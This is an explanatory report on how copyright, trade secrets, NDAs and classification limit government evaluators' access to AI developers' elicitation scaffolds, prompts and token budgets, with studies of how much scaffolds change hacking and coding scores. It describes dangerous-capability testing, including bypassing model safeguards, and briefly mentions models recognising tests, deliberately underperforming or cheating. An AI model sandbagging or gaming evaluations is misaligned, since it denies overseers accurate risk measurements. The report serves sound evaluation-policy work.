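# Intellectual property and confidentiality limits on government access to AI capability elicitation tools

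## What elicitation tools are and which public bodies use them

Several governments now have offices that test advanced AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. The results depend on both the model and the elicitation tools used with it, which include the instructions it receives, the programs it can operate, and the software that guides it through long tasks. AI developers build many of these tools for their own use and keep them confidential, and contractors build others under separate contracts. A government tester with full use of a model may therefore still lack the tools to find out what it can do. Even a tester that has the tools may not have the right to disclose how it got its results.

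Capability elicitation is the work testers do on a model after training to find the most it can do. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so if it is asked in one line to get into a server, it can at best describe how someone might try. If testers give the same model a command line and a few hundred attempts, it may get into the server.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists five techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into pieces. They can give it tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can have it produce many answers and keep the best one. They can put it inside an agent scaffold (often called a harness), which is software that lets the model act in steps, use tools and keep track of a task. They can also have several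 copies of the model criticise one another's work or debate it.

An older post, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, also describes training the model further on relevant tasks and bypassing the safeguards that block dangerous requests. These methods usually need the developer's help, at least when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The five techniques in the protocol mostly need good software and people who know how to use it, so software ownership matters a great deal to public testing.

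Testing a model with weak tools or too small a budget is called under-elicitation, and it makes the model look less able than it is. The error can be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks has the opposite effect and makes the score too high, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and measuring.

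How good a scaffold has to be depends on whose abilities the test is meant to estimate. AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A lone amateur won't have a developer's internal agent software, so a test with ordinary public tools may show fairly well what that person could do, but not what a state hacking unit could do. A developer could argue that its secret scaffold doesn't affect public risk because no outsider has it. That argument has some merit for amateurs, but it is much weaker if skilled outsiders can build something as good or if the developer is about to release the scaffold in a product.

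### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests the most capable models, often before release, and publishes research on how to test them. Responsibility for the institute is passing to the Cabinet Office under that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In October 2026 ministers promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

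AISI has no legal power to obtain a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

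The American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". In October, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reported the order's effects on NASA. The developer agreements and most of the model assessments date from the center's time as CAISI.

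NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It remains active under its new name, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

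The European AI Office, set up within the European Commission in 2024, supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has statutory powers to back its requests, and under the Act's timetable those requests became enforceable in August 2026.

### A test run from task to score

Suppose a developer called Larkfield lends a newly finished model to a public evaluator for two weeks before release. The evaluator wants to know whether the model can break into a small company's network without human help. Larkfield also lends the agent scaffold that its own security engineers use. This helps because the evaluator has only two weeks, while Larkfield's engineers have had months. In the tiers of testing that AISI sketched, a quick automated check gives low confidence that it has found a model's best performance. The next tier, which includes elicitation by hand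 for the particular model, allows one to two weeks.

The evaluator starts by building a task environment consisting of a simulated web server, staff laptop and database, all cut off from the internet. The evaluator then hides a random string of characters, the flag, in a file on the database. AISI often uses this "capture the flag" format, partly because it can be scored automatically by whether the model finds the string.

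The run begins when the scaffold sends the model a system prompt, which contains instructions that apply throughout the run, followed by a description of the task. Larkfield's system prompt is two pages long and covers how to plan an intrusion and when to give up on a line of attack. The model's first reply names a command. The loop, which is the core of the scaffold, extracts the command and passes it to a tool, in this case a program that lists the machines on a network. The loop then adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which replies with another command.

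By the fortieth round, the conversation is too long for the model to process at once, so the scaffold's memory component condenses it into a page of notes on passwords found, machines reached and dead ends. The evaluator has set a budget of two million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's input and output, and the run will stop when they are used up. After 1.3 million tokens, the model tries a password from the laptop on the database, opens the file and submits the string. The scorer, a few lines of code, compares the string with the flag and records a success. The transcript, a complete log of the prompts, commands and replies, is saved to the evaluator's disk.

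One success could be luck, so the evaluator makes ten runs. The model captures the flag in six. With the evaluator's own, simpler scaffold and the same budget, it manages two. (These figures are as invented as Larkfield.)

Ownership of the parts is scattered:

| Component | Who might own it |
|---|---|
| Model | Larkfield. It stays on the company's servers, and the evaluator sends requests to it. |
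| System prompt | Larkfield here. In other tests the evaluator writes its own. |
| Loop | Larkfield here. An open-source framework could supply a plainer one. |
| Tools | A mixture: free programs, commercial ones under licence, and perhaps a few that Larkfield wrote. |
| Memory | Larkfield, which may regard it as the cleverest part of the scaffold. |
| Token budget | Nobody owns a number, but a contract can make it confidential, and the developer's limits on use may cap it. |
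| Task environment | The evaluator, or a contractor that built it. It may contain other companies' software. |
| Scorer | The evaluator, or the same contractor. |
| Transcript | Open to dispute. The evaluator recorded it, but Larkfield's system prompt is in it. |

The evaluator could have avoided some of this by using Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, which includes scaffolds and grading. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes already use it. But Inspect doesn't include what Larkfield's engineers learned in months of work on this particular model, and in the invented case that knowledge accounts for the difference between two flags and six.

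### Four legal barriers

Copyright protects code as written, and it can protect a long prompt such as Larkfield's two pages, though a single short instruction is usually too slight to qualify. Because the owner controls copying, an evaluator needs a licence, usually with conditions, to install Larkfield's scaffold on its own machines, and further permission to give a copy to anyone else. Copyright doesn't protect the method behind the code, so copyright alone wouldn't stop the evaluator's engineers from writing their own version of the memory component if they understood how it selects what to keep.

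Trade secret law might protect Larkfield's memory method. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A list of prompts that Larkfield tried and found useless could also qualify, since a rival would pay to avoid repeating the failed attempts. Anyone who works out the method independently is free to use it, but an evaluator that learned it from Larkfield in confidence is not. Protection ends once the secret becomes public, so a developer has reason to worry that a government report could carelessly disclose it in an appendix.

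Contract is the most flexible barrier because the parties can agree to almost any terms. The usual form is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what a recipient of confidential information may reveal. Larkfield's NDA could cover details that copyright and trade secret law might not protect, such as the token budget, the score, or the fact that the test took place. An NDA binds only those who sign it, so each new organisation that wants to see the material will probably have to sign one too.

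Governments impose official secrecy by classifying information whose release could damage national security, and an official who discloses it may face prosecution. AI testing can involve classified information because realistic tests draw on knowledge of real threats. AISI notes that detailed work on how harm could come about often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors. CAISI's published mandate refers to unclassified evaluations, but the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also support testing in classified environments. Larkfield can waive its copyright or release the evaluator from an NDA, but it does not decide what is classified.

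A single transcript can fall under all four.

### Reproducing, publishing and sharing abroad

An evaluator with a finished test may want to tell the public about it, pass it to a foreign partner, or have another team repeat it. These goals have different requirements, although people tend to group them under the word "transparency". Losing one component can block any one of them while the others remain possible.

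Reproduction means that a second team repeats the test with the same model, scaffold, tasks and settings and compares the results. Suppose that after the two weeks, Larkfield lets the evaluator keep the system prompt and the loop but takes back the memory component. A second team at the evaluator writes a substitute for the memory, runs the test ten times and captures three flags. It can't tell whether the first team was lucky to capture six or whether the substitute is worse than the original. The evaluator therefore can't check its own work, even before the public or a foreign government is involved.

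To publish, the evaluator must be free to show its evidence, though it doesn't have to give anyone a working test. The obstacle is the system prompt. The evaluator has a copy, but the NDA forbids it to reveal the text. The transcript opens with that text, and the model's replies echo it throughout. The evaluator can publish the "six in ten" figure and withhold the transcript, but readers must then trust that the model broke in and didn't stumble on a flaw in the simulation. Or it can cut every passage that reveals the prompt and publish the rest, which may not be much.

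Sharing abroad looks easier, since the material goes to a few known recipients who can sign their own NDAs, but classification can still limit what is shared. Governments have reason to want such sharing. NIST lists joint exercises between the British and American institutes, and its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that a network of government bodies has agreed on practices for automated evaluations. Suppose, though, that the evaluator modelled its simulated network on a real intrusion that its country's intelligence service had observed, and the service classified the details. Even if Larkfield let the partner institute have the whole scaffold, including its memory, the partner would have no task environment to run it in. The partner could build its own simulated network and get a score, but it would learn very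 little from comparing that score with the original six in ten, because the tests would be different.

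## How much test results depend on the scaffold

Published comparisons rarely show a gap as large as the one in the invented test, where Larkfield's scaffold tripled the number of flags the model captured. If real developers' tools worked that well, a public evaluator without them would badly underestimate most models. But on software tasks, simple open scaffolds now do about as well as the developers' own coding products, and a bigger token budget can raise scores more than a better scaffold does. Proprietary tools may matter more in hacking, where governments do much of their testing, but the evidence there is mixed.

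### METR's comparison of four scaffolds

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. It takes most of these measurements with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics suspected that this made models look worse than they were, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. To check this, METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex in February 2026, and compared the results with its existing ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

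ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex resembles ReAct but has a better file editor. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents, which are extra copies of itself with narrower jobs such as searching the code. Codex and Claude Code give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

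METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, regardless of the scaffold. It also read transcripts of tasks on which the products had done far worse than METR's scaffolds, to check whether its own set-up was the cause. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

Neither product came out clearly ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

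A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. The analyst draws results at random from the original set, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates both time horizons, notes which scaffold is ahead, and repeats the process many times. A share near 50% means that neither scaffold leads consistently. A share of 14.5% means that Triframe led in about 85% of draws, which favors METR's scaffold but falls short of the roughly 95% that researchers usually want before they rule out chance. The shares don't measure the size of the lead, since a scaffold could be ahead by only one minute in 99% of draws.

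The 50.7% figure also doesn't prove that Claude Code and ReAct are equally good, because a test too coarse to separate them would give a similar result. When METR updated its tasks in January, it acknowledged that relatively few were still too hard for the newest models (METR, 2026), and tasks that a model nearly always solves are of little use for measuring its limits. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a large advantage than against a moderate one.

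METR lists other limitations. The products might need more tokens than simpler scaffolds, so METR reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, although METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. METR's integrations with the products were still rough, and telling the models not to give up early might have improved results moderately. Both products also suit work that a person checks on, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to make further changes, though no user was there to reply.

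METR's comparison has two more limits. METR's early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so it compared each product with the scaffold that seemed stronger for its model. An evaluator with only one scaffold might get worse results. Claude Code and Codex are also public products. A developer could have a better tool that it uses only for its own tests, as Larkfield did, and METR's comparison doesn't measure how much such a tool would add.

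### Other comparisons on one model

Most studies of scaffolds test each combination of model and scaffold only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether changing the scaffold affects a score more than rerunning the same test does. They tested seven models in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, an open scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for models to fix.

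On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically reversed the outcome of 13%, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model reversed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested in all three scaffolds, solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. A larger set of 447 tasks gave a tighter estimate. Averaged over four models, results with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out an average gap of more than 2 points.

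Some models still did worse in particular scaffolds. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, solving 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, against 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator could find OpenCode's problem with the length limit by reading transcripts. It would notice DeepSeek's lower score in mini-SWE-agent only if it tried more than one scaffold, but OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are both open.

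Some of the larger gaps between scaffolds in the literature partly reflect how well researchers connected each scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a study in which one model's scores spanned 27.4 points across five scaffolds. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold of its developer, xAI, than in SWE-agent, a public scaffold. Chance alone is an unlikely cause, since Liu and Han cite research in which scores from ten identical runs on that benchmark varied by up to 6 points. The scaffolds differed in many ways, and the public data aren't enough to tell which difference helped. But supporters of access to proprietary tools would expect this kind of gap.

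The advantage of better scaffolds may be shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the best agents from outside the institute with a simple ReAct agent on SWE-bench. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%. Later results showed signs of convergence, though AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the newest models. One plausible reason is that newer models do some of what scaffolds once did, such as breaking a problem into steps.

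*Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven scaffolds, partly supports the idea that stronger models depend less on the scaffold. On a measure with a lenient pass mark, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). On the share of tasks with full marks, there was almost no relationship (+0.16).

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, once in the developer's scaffold (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI) and once in a common scaffold, Terminus-2. Scores varied 5.2 times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of scaffold, partly because the models ranged from flagships to a "nano" version. The scaffold effect still spanned nearly 9 points, enough to matter for a model near a limit. The researchers concluded from transcripts that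 the developers' scaffolds let a model go back and correct its work, while Terminus-2 moved it straight from planning to execution to finishing. A public evaluator could add a correction step to its own scaffold without seeing the developers' code.

AISI cites a 2023 estimate that elicitation is equivalent to using five to twenty times more training compute. Models could do much less without help then, and the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. A public evaluator with a decent open scaffold already has many of the techniques behind the estimate, which doesn't show how much more the evaluator would gain from a developer's scaffold.

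### Token budgets

The largest effects in recent government work come from letting the model continue for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports what happened when the institute varied test-time compute, the computing power that a model uses while it works on a task. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, a rise in the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (AISI required 80% success here, so the figures don't compare directly with METR's.)

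Long tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the hardest ones first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator that keeps its old budget for consistency may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

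Extra budget doesn't help everywhere. The technical paper, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compares scores at typical published budgets with scores at much higher ones:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Highest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
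| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

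Feedback also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic in cyber tests because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. It is less realistic for someone planning a biological experiment, who might wait weeks for a result.

None of these gains required a developer's private software. McFadyen and colleagues used one ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect for all the main tests. Inspect's standard method of summarising long conversations did the same job as the memory component that Larkfield prizes. A scaffold needs a feature like this to use a large budget. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't have one, and in one of Liu and Han's runs it lost 11 of 45 attempts because the conversation exceeded the model's context limit.

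The cost is manageable for a government. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the company Irregular in March 2026, reports that a 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. Success rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

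METR (2026) sensibly suggests using a plain score only where extra spending barely changes it, and elsewhere using a measure that accounts for spending. Before an evaluator blames a low score on missing proprietary tools, it should check that neither its own budget nor the developer's usage cap stopped the model too early.

### Specialised hacking agents

Companies that sell automated hacking tools make some of the boldest claims for scaffolds. One of them, XBOW, sells penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. OpenAI had judged GPT-5 to be about as good at hacking as its earlier model o3. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) claims that XBOW's agent could break into nearly twice as many unique targets once GPT-5 replaced the previous models. This is a vendor's claim about its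 own product, and it compares models inside XBOW's platform, so it can't show how much the platform adds to GPT-5. If the claim is right, though, OpenAI's own tests missed an improvement that an outside company's tools revealed. The best tools for a dangerous task may then belong to a security contractor, in which case access to the developer's scaffold wouldn't be enough for government testers.

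*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), a paper from another vendor, the security company Alias Robotics, compares five scaffolds using the same model on 33 hacking tasks. Two general coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, solved 15 tasks each. The company's own established, specialised framework, CAI, solved 7, although it also had a $10 spending limit and a cap of 100 turns. Four of the scaffolds running side by side and sharing their findings solved 19, more than any scaffold solved alone.

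*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) compares specialised hacking scaffolds with a general one, Codex, on a public XBOW benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. With GPT-5, plain Codex solved an average of 67.3%, while MAPTA, a specialised system, solved 76.9%. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.2, where Codex solved 79.8% and PentestGPT V2, another specialised system, solved 85.0%. Adding security advice to Codex's instructions made its results worse. The researchers took the specialised systems' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the systems, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

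The choice of scaffold mattered more on a harder kind of task. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), the same model tried to exploit flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system. It solved 31 of 70 matched tasks in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode. Most of the difference came from Linux tasks. On one set of 20 Windows tasks, it solved 6 in OpenCode and 5 in Claude Code.

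Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 computers rather than on test machines, and scored each agent on the difficulty and seriousness of the weaknesses it found. With GPT-5, their own ARTEMIS scaffold scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, 19.4. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS had no clear advantage over CyAgent (48.6% against 45.9%). The researchers think that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of a complicated operation but doesn't add to its knowledge of hacking, so it doesn't help much on a small puzzle. One trial on one network can't establish the size of the effect, but an evaluator that tested only on puzzles could easily conclude that scaffolds don't matter. The researchers also published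 the ARTEMIS code, so any government can use the best scaffold in their comparison.

### A model near a risk threshold

Dhakal and colleagues' measured scores show how a scaffold can decide an official result. Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 75% of the 104 tasks (78 tasks), and the evaluator can't get MAPTA.

| Test | Tasks solved | Share | Over the threshold? |
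|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Codex, one attempt per task | 70 | 67.3% | No |
| GPT-5 in MAPTA | 80 | 76.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5 in Codex, success in either of two attempts | 81 | 77.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, one attempt per task | 96 | 92.3% | Yes |

With Codex, GPT-5 misses the threshold by eight tasks and escapes the safeguards. With MAPTA, the same model passes it by two.

Chance also affects the scores. Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but 22 tasks had different outcomes in the two. If a task's chance of success is *p*, two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single attempt. The variance of a whole pass is therefore about 22 ÷ 2 = 11, and its standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation, is √11, or about 3.3 tasks. The Codex score is 2.4 standard deviations below the threshold, so luck probably doesn't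 explain the shortfall. If MAPTA is about as variable, its score is only 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold, and a second run might well fall below it.

The third row suggests a way to manage without the missing tool. If the rule counts a task as solved when either of two attempts succeeds, GPT-5 reaches the threshold in plain Codex. MAPTA would presumably also score higher with two attempts, so the rule has to fix the number of attempts in advance. The real danger doesn't depend on the rule, because an attacker who can make a second attempt will do so.

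For most models, the scaffold won't change whether the score is above the threshold. GPT-5.5 scores far above it in Codex, and a model that solved 50 tasks would stay below it with any plausible improvement. If the best scaffold that the evaluator can't access adds about 10 points, scores from 65% to 75% (68 to 77 tasks) are inconclusive. An evaluator that gets a score in that range, as it would for GPT-5, should report that it can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

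### Where an open scaffold is enough

An open scaffold is usually enough for software and data tasks with automatic scoring. In Liu and Han's spreadsheet-editing tests, no two scaffolds differed by more than 2 points after allowing for chance. Different scaffolds can also rank models similarly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports agreement of 0.852, where 1 is perfect, on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks models to reproduce the computations in scientific papers. The evaluator should still try a second scaffold and read some transcripts, since faults like OpenCode's cut-off replies don't show up in a score. An open scaffold is probably also enough for self-contained hacking puzzles, if the model gets a large budget and several attempts.

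Open scaffolds are less dependable for browsing the web or dealing with people. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports agreement of only 0.151 on a benchmark of web tasks, so a different scaffold could rank the same models very differently. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by 27 points on customer service tasks for a simulated shop. That difference was 4 tasks out of 15, and chance could account for about half of it. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study that found differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants. These results are a good reason to use several scaffolds, but they don't show that a developer's private scaffold would be the best of them.

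Governments have the strongest case for borrowing a developer's proprietary tools when testing long attacks on real networks and difficult exploits, where planning and persistence matter more and the measured gaps between scaffolds are wider. Even for these tests, a government might do as well with ARTEMIS or a security contractor's tools as with the developer's.

There is very little evidence for biology and chemistry, because none of these comparisons varied the scaffold on tasks related to weapons. AISI acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may underestimate what models can do, since it doesn't always build scaffolds for particular tasks and often can't train the models further. Improving its own software could fix only the first of these problems.

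## Licences and non-disclosure agreements

Developers set the terms for products that anyone can install, such as Claude Code and Codex, in a standard public licence. For unreleased models and internal tools, the developer and the evaluator negotiate a contract, usually with an NDA. These contracts matter more to government testing, but the parties seldom publish them. The best public evidence of how they work comes from METR's accounts of its dealings with OpenAI.

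### Terms for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

OpenAI and Google released the code of Codex and Gemini CLI under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. Anyone may copy, change and share the code, as long as they include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The permission is irrevocable, so an evaluator can keep the exact version it used in a test and give it to a second team years later.

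Anthropic reserves all rights in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page for Claude Code requires a company that runs it inside its own product or service to install it exactly as Anthropic published it, and each end user to sign in with their own account or key. The rule covers hosted sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. An evaluator that uses Claude Code on its own machines probably isn't offering a service, but a contractor that hosts a testing platform for several national institutes might be. If so, the contractor couldn't alter the program to fix a fault or record more of what happens in a run unless Anthropic agreed to different terms.

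The company's general terms add further limits. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version offered to US federal agencies in 2025, barred customers from building a competing product with the services, from duplicating or reverse engineering them, and from helping anyone else to try. (Reverse engineering means working out how a product works by taking it apart or studying its behaviour.)

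| Question | Claude Code | Client code of Codex and Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| May the evaluator copy it? | For its own use, under Anthropic's terms | Yes, and it may give copies to others |
| May it modify the program? | Not in a hosted product or service, and Anthropic gives no general permission elsewhere | Yes, if it marks the changed files |
| May it reverse engineer the program? | No | It has no need to, because the code is public |
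| May it build a competing product? | No | Yes from the code, though the companies' service terms restrict competing models |
| May it publish test results? | The use restrictions contain no ban, but confidential information must stay secret | The code licence contains no ban |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* for ordinary business customers also include the ban on competing products. The ban covers competing products and services of any kind, while OpenAI and Google mainly restrict competing models. If an evaluator used Claude to help write a free agent scaffold that any government could run, a lawyer could argue that the scaffold competes with Claude Code. However, Anthropic would have little to gain from suing a government over it.

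Reverse engineering is a more practical worry. Claude Code has to send its instructions to the model, so an evaluator that controls the computer may be able to record them. If its engineers then wrote an open scaffold that planned and delegated work in the same way, Anthropic could call this duplication. With Codex, the engineers could read the code and copy parts of it. Anthropic's consumer terms ban decompiling (turning a program back into readable code) except where the law doesn't allow such a ban. EU law, for instance, protects some decompiling needed to make programs work together.

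Some older software licences forbade customers to publish benchmark results, but researchers have published many scores from Claude Code. The main obstacle in Anthropic's terms is the confidentiality clause, which covers anything the recipient would reasonably understand to be confidential, even if Anthropic has not labelled it. Under the federal terms, an agency could share such material only with employees, agents and advisers who needed it and had accepted similar duties. The agency also had to destroy the material when Anthropic asked, apart from backups and copies the law required it to keep. These limits might leave a second team without the material it needs to repeat the test.

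Under the same terms, the agency also kept its rights in what it sent to the model and owned what came back, and Anthropic could not train on either. An evaluator needs the ban on training because a model that has trained on a secret test will score too well on it. But owning the model's replies doesn't give an agency rights in Anthropic's own instructions, even if they appear in the same transcript. An agency that wanted more rights had to negotiate a written addendum.

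### Open programs and closed servers

An open licence covers only the part of a coding product that runs on the user's computer. In Codex, this includes the agent loop and the tools. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, along with the software that receives requests, limits how many a customer can send and filters some of them. An evaluator who has copied all of the Codex client may still be unable to repeat a test after OpenAI withdraws the model or changes how its servers handle requests.

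METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is a small example. The interface OpenAI provided had no option for requesting several replies to the same message at once. Although METR had full control of its own scaffold, the missing option made the scaffold use more tokens for each action, and METR raised its budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used until then.

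Developers also withhold much of a model's reasoning. A modern model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and ordinary customers typically see a summary of them or nothing. Evaluators want the raw text because it may show whether the model recognised the test, deliberately underperformed or looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI gave METR an endpoint with visible reasoning for the November evaluation, but the endpoint lacked zero data retention, so OpenAI could keep a record of the tasks METR sent. METR examined visible reasoning in 81 transcripts and hoped to do the same across all its main tests in future.

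### The 2024 copyright decision and safe harbours

Researchers who test a model without the developer's agreement face legal risks beyond breach of contract. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners sought an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but a search for bias may not count as security research.

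The Register recommended against the new exemption, and the Librarian followed the advice. The Register accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the harm to researchers came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. A company that dislikes an experiment can close the researcher's account, limit requests, or sue for breach of the terms of service. An exemption from section 1201 would prevent none of this, and the Register suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

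The decision left AI red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, without a specific copyright exemption. This matters less to government evaluators because CAISI and AISI test by agreement with developers and so rarely need to bypass access controls. Section 1201 also has an exception for authorised investigative, protective, information security and intelligence work by US officials and government contractors, although a general capability test might fall outside it. But government evaluators rely on outside researchers for many of their open tools, including ARTEMIS, and fear of a lawsuit may deter those researchers from building more.

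A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules from some of these consequences. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, listed liability for copyright or contract violations among the main risks of outside testing. Several organisations had asked it for a safe harbour covering research into AI risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a narrower version that would protect good-faith researchers and auditors only if they followed established best practices. They add this condition partly to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

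The effect would depend on which consequences the safe harbour covered. A promise not to sue would help the engineers who studied Claude Code's instructions and wrote an open scaffold, if it covered reverse engineering. It wouldn't stop Anthropic from closing their accounts, so Anthropic would also have to promise continued access. Developers would reasonably want a way to exclude rivals that presented product development as research. Even a generous safe harbour would only let people study what they could already access. It wouldn't oblige a developer to lend an internal scaffold or release an evaluator from a signed NDA.

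### What OpenAI gave METR

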